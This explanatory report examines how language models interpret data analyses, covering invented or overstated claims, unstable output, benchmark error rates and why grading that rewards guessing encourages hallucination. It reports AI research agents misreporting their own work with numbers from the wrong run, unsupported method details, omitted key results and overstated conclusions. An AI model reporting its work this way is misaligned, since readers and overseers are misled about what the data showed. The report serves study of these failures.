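# Language models as interpreters of data analyses: invented facts, unstable output and human review

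## What does a language model do when it interprets an analysis?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word, or piece of a word, should come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and many people now use them to explain the results of a data analysis in words. An analyst runs a regression, tabulates a survey or sorts customers into groups, then gives the output to a model and asks what it means. The reply may be a name for each group, a paragraph for a management report, or a list of findings with advice.

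An analysis usually starts with a table that has one row per item (a customer, a patient, a journal article) and one column per recorded attribute. Ordinary statistical software computes results from the table, such as means, counts, regression coefficients and assignments of items to groups. The interpretation comes last and explains in writing what the results mean. Until recently, a person wrote it. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), a survey of systems that use language models for data work, divides that work into six stages, one of which is interpretation and explanation.

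An interpretation is harder to check than the statistic it describes. A reader who doubts a mean can recompute it, but to check a sentence about the mean, the reader has to work out exactly what the sentence means and then what in the data would support it.

### What a clustering yields

Clustering makes the gap between results and meaning easy to see. A clustering algorithm sorts items into clusters, groups whose members resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. One of the most common, k-means, works only on numbers. The analyst sets the number of clusters in advance; the default is eight in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. The algorithm picks that many starting centres, assigns every item to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the centres settle. It outputs the coordinates of the centres,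 a whole-number label for each item, and the sum of squared distances between items and their centres. It does not name the clusters, and it returns as many as the analyst requested whether or not the data fall into natural groups.

A cluster has no correct name to discover either. *What are the true clusters?* (2015) argues that what counts as a good clustering depends on the context and the aim, so researchers have to state which kind of cluster they need. A retailer planning a mailing and one planning a new branch could reasonably want to group the same customers differently.

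*How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) describes the same gap in bibliometrics, the study of scientific literature through its citations. An analyst writes a search query, retrieves papers, clusters them and describes the clusters. One common method links two papers by the number of references they share, so the algorithm can group papers on a subject without processing any text about it. Analysts then read the central papers in each group, look for recurring terms and write a label. Language models now take over this last step.

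From here on, this report uses a made-up example. A shop has records of 1,000 customers with two columns, age and spending, and an algorithm has sorted the customers into three clusters.

| Cluster | Customers | Mean age | Mean spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 34 | 120 |
| B | 300 | 52 | 410 |
| C | 200 | 41 | 95 |

### Three ways to supply the material

The shop could give a model this small table, all 1,000 rows, or access to a programming tool with the rows loaded into it. Even if the prompts were otherwise identical, the amount of work left to the model would differ a great deal.

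**Computed statistics.** When the model receives only the small table, it has to choose which differences to report, do any remaining arithmetic (shares, ratios, rankings) and describe the results. It cannot recover the individual values behind the averages. A mean age of 52 in cluster B could come from three hundred people in their early fifties or from a group in which half are 32 and half are 72.

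**Raw rows.** If someone pastes the rows into the prompt, the model must first compute the statistics itself. It has to pick out the rows that belong to B, add up their spending, count them and divide, all while generating text. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, trace the difficulty to attention, the mechanism by which a model combines the parts of its input. Attention takes weighted averages, which are poorly suited to counting. For example, in a count of distinct users who reported an error, a user who reports twice should count once, but the second record still enters the average and usually shifts it. They also note that models grow less reliable at grouped statistics as the input gets longer.

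Row order can matter too, although it doesn't affect a mean. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) moved rows with faulty values to different positions in tables, leaving the contents and the correct answer unchanged. GPT-5 Mini, reading the tables directly, found every relevant faulty row 43.9% of the time when those rows were near the top and 60.6% of the time when they were near the bottom.

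In *LangLasso* (Buchmüller, Collaris and colleagues, 2026), a user draws a loop around a group of points on a chart, and GPT-5 mini describes what sets the group apart. The study compared descriptions when the model received precomputed statistics (minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and a measure of the distance between two distributions), a 20% sample of the rows, or all of the rows. Two of the four datasets were too long to supply in full. Another comparison used a dataset of 2,212 real customers in four clusters. For one cluster, the description based on statistics gave incomes of about 30,000 against 60,000. Descriptions based on the sample used phrases like "much less spending" and occasionally included a theme that the data did not support, such as a greater response to promotions. The comparison is small and qualitative, but it fits a division of labour in which the statistics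 are computed beforehand and the model copies them into its description.

**Tools.** In the third arrangement, the model is an AI analyst, which writes and runs the analysis code as well as interpreting the results. The model writes a few lines of Python, a computer runs them and returns the output as text, and the model either writes more code or answers. *SleuthBench* (2026), a test of whether models can find patterns hidden in tables, uses this arrangement and keeps the table out of the prompt, on the grounds that models alone are unreliable even at looking up a cell.

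Running code gets the arithmetic right if the code is correct, but the model has more to decide than it did with the small table, because it must now choose the computation. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) found that agents usually chose the right tables and columns, and that most failures came from planning the wrong calculation or implementing it badly. Someone must also decide how to handle faulty values, such as whether to correct a customer's age of 340 or drop the row. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy changed little when they marked every relevant faulty cell for models that could run code, but was 39.0 to 59.1 percentage points higher than with the marked tables when they supplied tables with the errors already repaired.

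Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, gave models the same multiple-choice questions with raw numbers, with code, and with both. On one benchmark, where guessing scores 40.1%, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 65.3% with raw numbers, 70.4% with code and 78.0% with both. Code did not always help. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 63.5% with raw numbers but 56.4% with code alone. The coding agents also trusted their code's output too much. One question was whether the period of a square wave changed over time. The model's code looked for points where the series changed sign. It ran correctly and found none in the second half, so the model took that stretch to be constant, but the wave's pattern had changed in a way that sign changes could not reveal.

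### One paragraph, five claims

Suppose now that a model receives the small table of customers and produces the following, which is also constructed:

> Cluster B makes up 30% of customers but 61% of spending. Cluster C is the youngest group. Customers in B are retired people who prefer to buy in shops. Spending in cluster C is falling. Age drives spending.

The paragraph is fluent, and a busy manager would probably accept it. To check it, a reader has to break it into claims, which are statements that can be checked one at a time. Here each sentence contains one claim.

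The sentence about B's share is a derived claim. Neither of its figures appears in the table, but both follow from it. B has 300 of the 1,000 customers, which is 30%. Multiplying customers by mean spending gives 60,000 for A, 123,000 for B and 19,000 for C, a total of 202,000, so B accounts for 60.9% of spending.

Cluster C is not the youngest group. Its mean age is 41 and A's is 34.

The data neither support nor contradict the claim about retired people who like shops, because the table has no column for employment or for where people buy. The model may have made the claim because the higher age and higher spending resemble a familiar marketing type.

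The data contain no dates, so they can't show whether spending in C is falling, rising or flat. C does have the lowest mean spending, and in ordinary prose it is easy to write "falling" when the data support only "low".

The last claim presents a pattern as cause and effect, and the pattern itself is doubtful. Mean spending falls from 120 in the youngest cluster to 95 in the middle one, then rises to 410 in the oldest. Even if spending rose steadily with age, three pairs of averages could not show whether the cause was age, income, household size or something else that goes with age.

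### Faithful to the data, true of the world

Faithfulness is the agreement of a claim with the results or data that the model received. Factuality is the agreement of a claim with the world, whether or not the supplied data bear on it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, drew the distinction for one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith would stand for mayor of London and never mentioned the year of the election. A model's summary included "2016". That was correct, and the model could not have got it from the article. (The same summary also renamed him Zac Goldwin.)

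Maynez and colleagues count any content that the source does not support as a hallucination, even if it is true, like the year. They exempt paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the source, so the 61% is not a hallucination. They also distinguish hallucinations that misuse material in the source, such as calling C the youngest group, from those that add outside material, such as the retired shoppers. Correct additions can be useful background, but over 90% of the additions in their sample of summaries were wrong, though the models that wrote them are now long obsolete.

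Other researchers use the word "hallucination" differently. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures hallucination against the model's input and its training data, and treats factual correctness as a separate matter. In one example, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A model that has to answer from the document and replies "Paris" is factually correct but has hallucinated. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a passage lists Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination, while a researcher in general question answering might not. The paper proposes first specifying the reference and a rule for which source takes precedence in a conflict. Each claim is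 then true, false or unknown with respect to that reference, and only a false claim makes the text a hallucination.

The number of hallucinations counted depends on the definition. With the customer table as the reference, Liu and colleagues would label the claim about retired shoppers unknown and would call the paragraph a hallucination only because of the sentence about C's age. Maynez and colleagues would count the claim about retired shoppers as well. Their stricter rule seems better for interpretations of data, because a manager reads such a paragraph as an account of what the data showed and cannot tell which sentences came from somewhere else. Under this rule, a hallucination is a fluent claim that the supplied data contradict or do not support. The word is also used for claims that are false about the world, so anyone who reports a hallucination rate has to specify which of the two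 they measured.

A claim can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose the shop phones everyone in cluster B and learns that most of them do prefer to buy in shops. That part of the claim is factual but still unfaithful, because the model had no evidence for it and would have produced the same sentence if the calls had shown the opposite. Conversely, if the spending column mixes two currencies, the 61% is faithful to the table but false of the customers.

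Grounding means tying each claim to the specific data or source that supports it. The 61% is grounded in three counts, three means and a division. Grounding the claim about C's age requires comparing 41 with 34, which makes the error hard to miss. No cell supports the claim about retired shoppers. The reference given for a claim can also be wrong. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez gave a model only a search query and had it describe a literature with references. Many of the references matched real papers by title, but fewer matched when the year and first author also had to be correct.

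Four of the five claims about the customers contradict the table or add something that isn't in it. How often this happens in real interpretations has to be measured. Invented content is one risk of having a model interpret an analysis. The other is instability, meaning that the answer can change when someone repeats the same request with the same data and settings. A reader who sees only one answer can't tell whether it would change. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 41 university-level data science questions a hundred times each. On the hard questions about regression and classification, the model gave fully correct answers about as often as it failed.

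## What mistakes appear in the written interpretations?

Researchers have checked many real interpretations claim by claim in finance, medicine, forecasting and machine learning. The errors they report fall into seven types, with some overlap.

| Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Wrong figure | A number differs from the computed result, or belongs to another result |
| Wrong comparison or direction | The text reverses a ranking or a trend, or compares things that do not match |
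| Omitted result | The text leaves out a result that would change the reader's conclusion |
| Unsupported addition | The text adds something that the data neither show nor contradict |
| Overstated strength | The claim is broader or more certain than the data allow |
| Unwarranted cause | The text turns an association into an effect |
| Invented source | The reference does not exist, or the cited work does not support the sentence |

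### A real case of each

A wrong figure can come from a bad calculation. One company's annual report stated that a fund had paid $20.2 million for a 90% interest in a venture, and that the venture had bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) hid the $20.2 million and asked models to work it out from the rest of the report. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro got the right answer. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the purchase price, which gives $55.9 million, and left out the mortgage on the property. A table in the report listed the company's 18.1% share of that mortgage as $7.2 million, so the full debt was about $39.7 million. That leaves $22.4 million of equity, and 90% of that is $20.2 million.

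A figure can also be a genuine result reported as a measure of something else. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked the numbers in papers by AI research agents against the files the agents had saved. These agents are programs built on language models that run experiments and write them up. One paper reported that a method increased the number of CNOT gates, a basic operation in a quantum computer, by a factor of 1.57. In the agent's files, 1.57 was the number of seconds that one step had taken. *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (2026), a classification of faults in writing about data, distinguishes figures whose value is wrong from figures whose value is right but is attached to the wrong period, population or sample.

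Another agent's paper compared an error of 0.045 with one of 0.026, but the comparison was meaningless because the 0.045 was a standard deviation from a different experiment. *FrontierMat* (2026), a multiple-choice test, withholds some outcomes of materials research and asks models which findings a study reported. On a question about thermistors (temperature-sensitive resistors), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose a trend opposite to the measured one. This case differs a little from interpreting given results, because the model had to infer the trend and could not read it from a table.

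*ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a team of 30 AI agents that turns experimental results into a finished paper. One paper the agents wrote compared ways of training a program to outline pets in photographs. Its clearest result was that with only 25 labelled images, every method that left a pretrained model unchanged and trained a small part on top of it beat both methods that retrained a whole model. The abstract left this result out and described the testing procedure instead, although all 926 numbers the system had tagged for checking were right.

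Unsupported additions are often about the method. Alfaqeeh and colleagues discuss one agent's paper, which described the model as including a term that the final simulation never applied.

Another ScientistCrew paper opened with the sentence "Label noise lowers the accuracy of linear classifiers". Label noise means wrong answers in the training data. The experiment had tested only logistic regression, one of many linear classifiers.

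*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) has the best examples of unwarranted causal claims. One abstract reported that among women who had had gestational diabetes, each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk of type 2 diabetes". In ChatGPT-4o's summary, every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". The summary presents the healthy choices as the cause of the lower risk, whereas the abstract's wording allows for other differences between the women.

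Some mistakes concern sources. An early version of ScientistCrew produced a paper that dated the scikit-learn publication to 2018 instead of 2011. The paper also described MentorNet, a method for training on mislabelled data, as selecting the examples with the smallest errors, when it actually learns how much weight to give each example. Earlier chatbots invented whole references, a problem that Walters and Wilder had documented by 2023, according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues.

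### Rates on models from 2024 and 2025

*FAITH* has the clearest figures on numerical mistakes. It uses the section of American annual reports in which managers comment on the year's results. It hides one number in a sentence and asks the model to recover it from the tables and the neighbouring sentences. The main test has 2,406 hidden numbers from 453 large companies, with about 19 tables per report. *FAITH* sorts the numbers by the work needed to recover them, from copying one cell to combining three or more quantities.

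| Model | Copy one cell (1,606 items) | Compare one quantity across periods or categories (635) | Combine two quantities (135) | Combine three or more (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 94.0% | 96.3% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.0% | 82.6% | 94.1% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 90.4% | 77.8% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.7% | 40.9% | 53.3% | 10.0% |

The paper concludes that accuracy drops as calculations grow more complex, but the evidence is weaker for the two best models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on questions with two quantities than on copying, and the gap between 90% and 80% in the last column is a single question. A smaller, hand-labelled set contains eight more questions of the kind in that column. Gemini 2.5 Pro got six of them right, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 got three each. These questions are probably harder, but 18 are too few to show by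 how much.

The test may also overstate the leading models' accuracy, because the authors kept a number only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged that a reader could work it out, and then tested those same models along with others. Many of the weaker models' errors were in scale, such as "$150" for "$150 million". The authors report that correcting those alone would raise Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on values from 37.0% to 57.7%.

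While *FAITH* tests single numbers, *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tests whole answers. Its benchmark, ConDABench, has 1,420 problems from 338 published articles and notebooks, with the original data. Because real questions are often vague, a second model plays the user and answers any questions from the model being tested. A judge model (a language model that scores text) then compares the final answer with the published one, and it agreed with human graders 88% of the time. When models could run code, OpenAI's o3 did best, with 81.1% of answers correct, compared with 70.2% for the chat version of GPT-5 and 59.0% for GPT-4o. On the 103 problems whose published answers had been hardest to reproduce, o3 scored 54.4%.

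Some of these failures come from how a model defines a term, not from how it interprets the result. One example problem concerns the correlation between budget and rating for low-budget horror films. The published answer, -0.126, is correct if "low-budget" means under a million dollars. A model that picks another threshold without asking will get a different figure, and the judge will mark it wrong even if the model describes that figure accurately.

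Dutta and colleagues list eight kinds of failure, including faulty reasoning, misread context, arithmetic slips, hallucination and confusion over dates. Most of their examples are hypothetical, but some come from actual runs. With OpenAI's o4-mini, the plots often suggested a different conclusion from the code's output, and some answers treated months as years or decades. Raising the model's reasoning setting did not reliably improve its score, which was 65.0% at low, 72.5% at medium and 67.2% at high. The list also includes generic answers, such as a sentence saying that the data rose over time with slight fluctuations. Such a sentence is useless because it is true of so many datasets, but a count of false claims would not include it.

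In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower kind of interpretation, the explanation of a single forecast. They trained four forecasting models on a French household's weekly electricity use. For three of them, they used two common methods, SHAP and LIME, to compute attributions, which are scores for how far each input pushed a prediction up or down. An attribution of +0.23 for last week's consumption, for example, means that high use last week raised the forecast. GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-R1 then wrote explanations for a lay reader, with or without attributions, under eight styles of prompt. After excluding combinations that made no sense, the researchers had 660 explanations, which GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 scored from 1 to 5.

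The choice of writing model mattered most. On accuracy, GPT-4o averaged 4.73, DeepSeek-R1 4.71 and Llama 3 4.18. Attributions made little difference, with explanations averaging 4.53 with SHAP, 4.57 with LIME and 4.49 without any, even though the accuracy rubric included getting the signs and rough sizes of the attributions right. A model with no information about what drove a forecast could evidently write an account that the judges found nearly as accurate, which is a reason to distrust the scores. No person rated the explanations, and an average of 4.7 doesn't show how many of them contained a false claim.

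In the study's most striking result, explanations of SARIMAX, a classical statistical model whose coefficients an expert can interpret directly, scored lowest. The study calls this a paradox on the grounds that SARIMAX was also the more accurate forecaster. However, SARIMAX explained more of the variation than only two of the three machine-learning models. XGBoost, the third, explained more than SARIMAX and also received the highest-scoring explanations.

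### Conclusions that grow in the retelling

Peters and Chin-Yee measured overstatement in 4,900 summaries written by ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of these, 4,300 covered 200 abstracts, half from general science journals such as *Nature* and half from medical journals. The other 600 covered 100 full clinical articles.

The authors then marked whether each text, original or summary, contained a generalised conclusion. A conclusion counted as generalised if it did any of the following:

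- made a claim about a whole category without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- put a result in the present tense
- recommended an action

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When the models were simply asked to summarise the same abstracts, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries contained one, as did 89 of Llama 3.3 70B's and 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Across the full data, none of the Claude models differed significantly from the originals. Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more common, except with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose count fell from 31 to 24. ChatGPT-4o's count rose from 65 to 80 when the prompt told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

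The study also compared 100 of the clinical articles with summaries by experts at *NEJM Journal Watch*, which digests medical research for doctors. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalised conclusions. The odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the models did not generalise 4.85 times as often. If experts generalised in 30% of summaries, for instance, the models would do so in about 68%.

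The summaries counted in these rates vary in how much harm they could do. Llama 3.3 called the drug dulaglutide an effective and safe option for young people with type 2 diabetes. The trial had found that two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. Llama's summary could mislead a doctor. The study also counted a summary in which DeepSeek wrote that bariatric surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers, where the abstract had "was associated". Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements are sometimes justified, and they did not judge whether the original papers' claims were justified. Their rates measure how often a summary made a broader claim than its source, which can happen without the summary being wrong.

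### What current models still get wrong

The models in those studies are now old. The most detailed audit of recent work is in *ScientistCrew*, from November 2026. Two people checked five machine-learning papers against the underlying results. The ScientistCrew system wrote two of the papers, and a single agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote the other three.

| What the raters checked | Number checked | Errors |
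|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 618 | 1 |
| Sentences citing other work | 82 | 1 |
| References | 78 | 0 |
| Sentences making a claim | 179 | 5 |

The wrong number was a p-value that the results did not reproduce. The faulty citation only partly supported its sentence. All five bad claims overstated what the experiments showed. One, for example, was the unqualified claim that a measure of accuracy "does not improve", when the paper's own table showed an improvement in one setting. On the two tasks that both systems wrote up, ScientistCrew and the single agent each made three errors, although ScientistCrew generated about ninety times as much text in the process. Its elaborate checks on numbers did not prevent overstatement. The sample is small, and Nguyen and Bagci were auditing their own system on mostly simple experiments.

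Results are much worse on harder work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined papers by nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, that each attempted fifteen open problems in the sciences. They labelled 211 numbers that reported a result in 18 of the papers, and 53 lacked support. Of these, 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, measure or run, and the other six appeared nowhere in the agent's files. The sampling favoured numbers that a program had already traced. In a new set of eight papers, roughly three numbers in ten lacked support after a correction for this.

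One audit found 1 bad number in 618 and another found three in ten, but they covered different tasks and different agents. The small studies in *ScientistCrew* kept their results in a few files, whereas a long research project leaves thousands of entries with similar names, and an agent can easily pick the wrong one. The agents also differed in how accurately they described their work. When an official judge model compared each paper's description with the code, none of GPT-6 Astra's papers failed, while 28% of Claude Opus 5.5's did. For six of the other agents, between 56% and 84% failed.

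*DataSTORM* (2026) describes a system that queries large databases and writes reports from what it finds. One of its authors checked 50 numerical claims from 18 reports against the query results that the reports cited. Forty-three claims matched, five did not and two were unclear. None of the queries behind the claims was substantively wrong, so at least some errors arose when the system turned a correct table into a sentence.

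*FrontierMat* measures how often models add unsupported findings. On questions with several correct answers, 83% of the wrong answers from five general-purpose models included at least one finding that the study did not support, and 49% contained every correct finding plus at least one extra. Claude Opus 5.5 chose an average of 3.03 options when the correct number averaged 2.33. GPT-6 Astra added fewer findings but left out correct ones on 30% of the problems, so a model may avoid unsupported additions partly by omitting results.

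Miscalculated numbers and invented references, for which early chatbots were notorious, have become rare when an agent works from saved results. Misplaced numbers still appear in large projects, and overstatement appears even in small, tidy ones. Unsupported additions remain common where a model has to separate what a study found from what it might plausibly have found. It is hard to judge how common unwarranted causal claims are, because audits tend to count them as overstatement and people disagree about them. The two *ScientistCrew* raters disagreed on only one claim, in which the paper credited an improvement to one part of a system although the experiment had changed several parts at once.

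### Why a false claim is hard to notice

A language model writes false sentences in the same way as true ones (the next section explains how), so the style gives readers little warning of a mistake. A person's writing, by contrast, sometimes becomes hedged or vague at a weak point.

Searching the results for a doubtful number may not help either. Alfaqeeh and colleagues automated that search, and it accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers because the same values occurred somewhere. One paper presented 0.1000 as an experimental result. The value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match was a configuration setting.

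Readers miss overstatements for a different reason, which is that the claim extends a true result. Someone who checks the sentence about linear classifiers will find an experiment in which label noise did lower the accuracy of one. To object, they have to think of the linear classifiers that nobody tested. ScientistCrew's checking agent passed a similar sentence because it could link it to a true result about logistic regression.

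The same problem occurs outside AI-written reports. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026), which tests whether models can find errors in financial statements, cites *FAITH* as showing that top models fall from 95.6% on simple lookups to near 0% on calculations with several variables. Both figures have a basis in *FAITH*, but 95.6% is Claude Sonnet 4's score on the whole test. That model scored 97.0% on lookups and 80.0% on the hardest calculations, and the scores near zero belong to weaker models. Because the sentence is clear and has a citation, a reader would have no reason to suspect the error without seeing *FAITH*'s table of results.

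### Why one hallucination rate means little

The error rate in the *ScientistCrew* audit depends on what is counted. The raters found seven errors in 957 checks, or 0.7%. The rate rises to 2.8% when only sentences that make a claim are counted, and all five papers contained at least one error.

To be usable, an error rate therefore needs a stated unit, a denominator and a rule for doubtful cases. The 83% from *FrontierMat* is a share of wrong answers, and the share of all answers would be far lower. *DataSTORM*'s error rate is 10%, or 14% if the two unclear claims count as errors. Peters and Chin-Yee's figures would be lower if a change of tense did not count. A hallucination rate depends on which of the definitions described earlier is used.

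How often a model makes mistakes can also depend on how the data are presented. Panda planted errors in companies' accounts and asked models to find them. The best-calibrated model, which raised no false alarms, found every error when the accounts gave exact figures and 79% when the figures were rounded, as they are in published accounts.

Finally, the same criteria can produce different counts depending on which model applies them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had two judge models apply one set of integrity criteria to the same 30 papers by AI agents. The official judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed six papers, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed twelve.

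## Why do models state things the data do not contain?

In the made-up paragraph about the shop, the same process produced the correct figure for cluster B's share of customers and the unfounded sentence about retired people. Language models are first pretrained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Pretraining rewards plausible text and has no step that checks claims. "Customers in B are retired people" is plausible in a marketing report, so the model writes it as fluently as the correct 30% figure.

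Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, and that many survive later training because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

### Errors that pretraining makes unavoidable

The first part of the argument is a proof, which connects writing a statement to the easier task of judging one. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random errors. A language model can sort this pile if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The proof shows that a model that sorts badly must also write errors:

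error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

For birthdays the fraction is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training text they make up. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its training score just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

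Sorting works well for spelling, which follows patterns, but fails for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. By the paper's rule of thumb, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, "if you know", it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

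A private dataset is an extreme case. The employment status of the shop's customers presumably does not appear in the training text, so a sentence about it can be right only by luck or because these customers resemble others. Calling C the youngest cluster is a different kind of error, because the table shows which cluster is youngest. Kalai and colleagues attribute some mistakes of this kind to a model that suits the task poorly. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, partly because models process text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one.

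The proof does not show that hallucination is inevitable, because it applies to models that match the statistics of their training text. A program that always answered "I don't know" would never make an error. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that hallucination is avoidable because models can abstain when uncertain.

### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to reduce such errors. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing never lowers the score. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

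Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and no answer earns 0. A model that has probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)L on average by answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). For a test to reward answering only above a confidence t, it has to set L = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 0.75 needs a penalty of 0.75/0.25, or 3 points.

| Confidence threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering when 60% sure |
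|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but that penalty corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes this error, and the same researchers' version of the 2025 paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives the correct value, 3.

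Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. A more cautious model can score lower under this grading. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of those answers wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

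They propose stating the scoring rule in the question. In the *Nature* version they tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Without a stated rule, the safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would drop it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

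### Does stating the penalty stop the guessing?

Telling models the scoring rule helps, but not enough. With an effective penalty of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that models kept answering as the stated penalty rose. Instructing them to use their stated confidence to avoid the penalty made no real difference. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule provides an incentive but can't ensure that a model estimates its own accuracy correctly.

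The wording of the instruction matters too. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) told models to pass on a question whenever their confidence fell below a threshold. The prompt written for GPT-4o barely worked on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which passed on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Finding a prompt that worked required generating 20 paraphrases. An instruction such as "say so if you are unsure" may therefore work with one model and have almost no effect on another.

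*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training and reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Training one model to follow any confidence threshold a user states is harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier failed attempts, and some researchers concluded that a single model could not do it.

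*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) also objects that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes but never separate the two by experiment. The criticism is fair, though the large differences between models suggest that missing knowledge is not the only cause. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe, which no model could have known anything about, and explicitly allowed the answer "NA". Overall, the models made something up in 33.6% of answers, but the rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B.

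The guessing argument fits interpretations less neatly than quiz questions, because a description of customers has no answer key and can be mostly right. Raters can still create an incentive to guess. In the forecasting study by Lukassen and colleagues, judge models barely lowered their scores for explanations that rested on no information. If raters score this way, a model loses almost nothing by inventing a reason and gains little by writing "the data do not show why".

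### When the data contradict what a model has learned

When a model interprets a data analysis, its input contains at least part of the answer. That input can contradict what the model learned in pretraining, which researchers call a context-memory conflict. For instance, if a shop's biggest spenders were teenagers, a model might describe them as prosperous older customers because that pattern is more familiar.

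Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, measured how often something like this happens. They turned answers to questions about Czech and Slovak local matters into small sets of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. They made counterfactual versions by swapping in other real names, places or dates of the same type, and fictional versions by swapping in invented ones. This gave 2,847 sets of one to nine facts. Nine open-weight models, with 1.7 billion to 122 billion parameters, then put every set into a sentence or two in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. The prompt told them to use only the given facts and to preserve all numbers and dates exactly.

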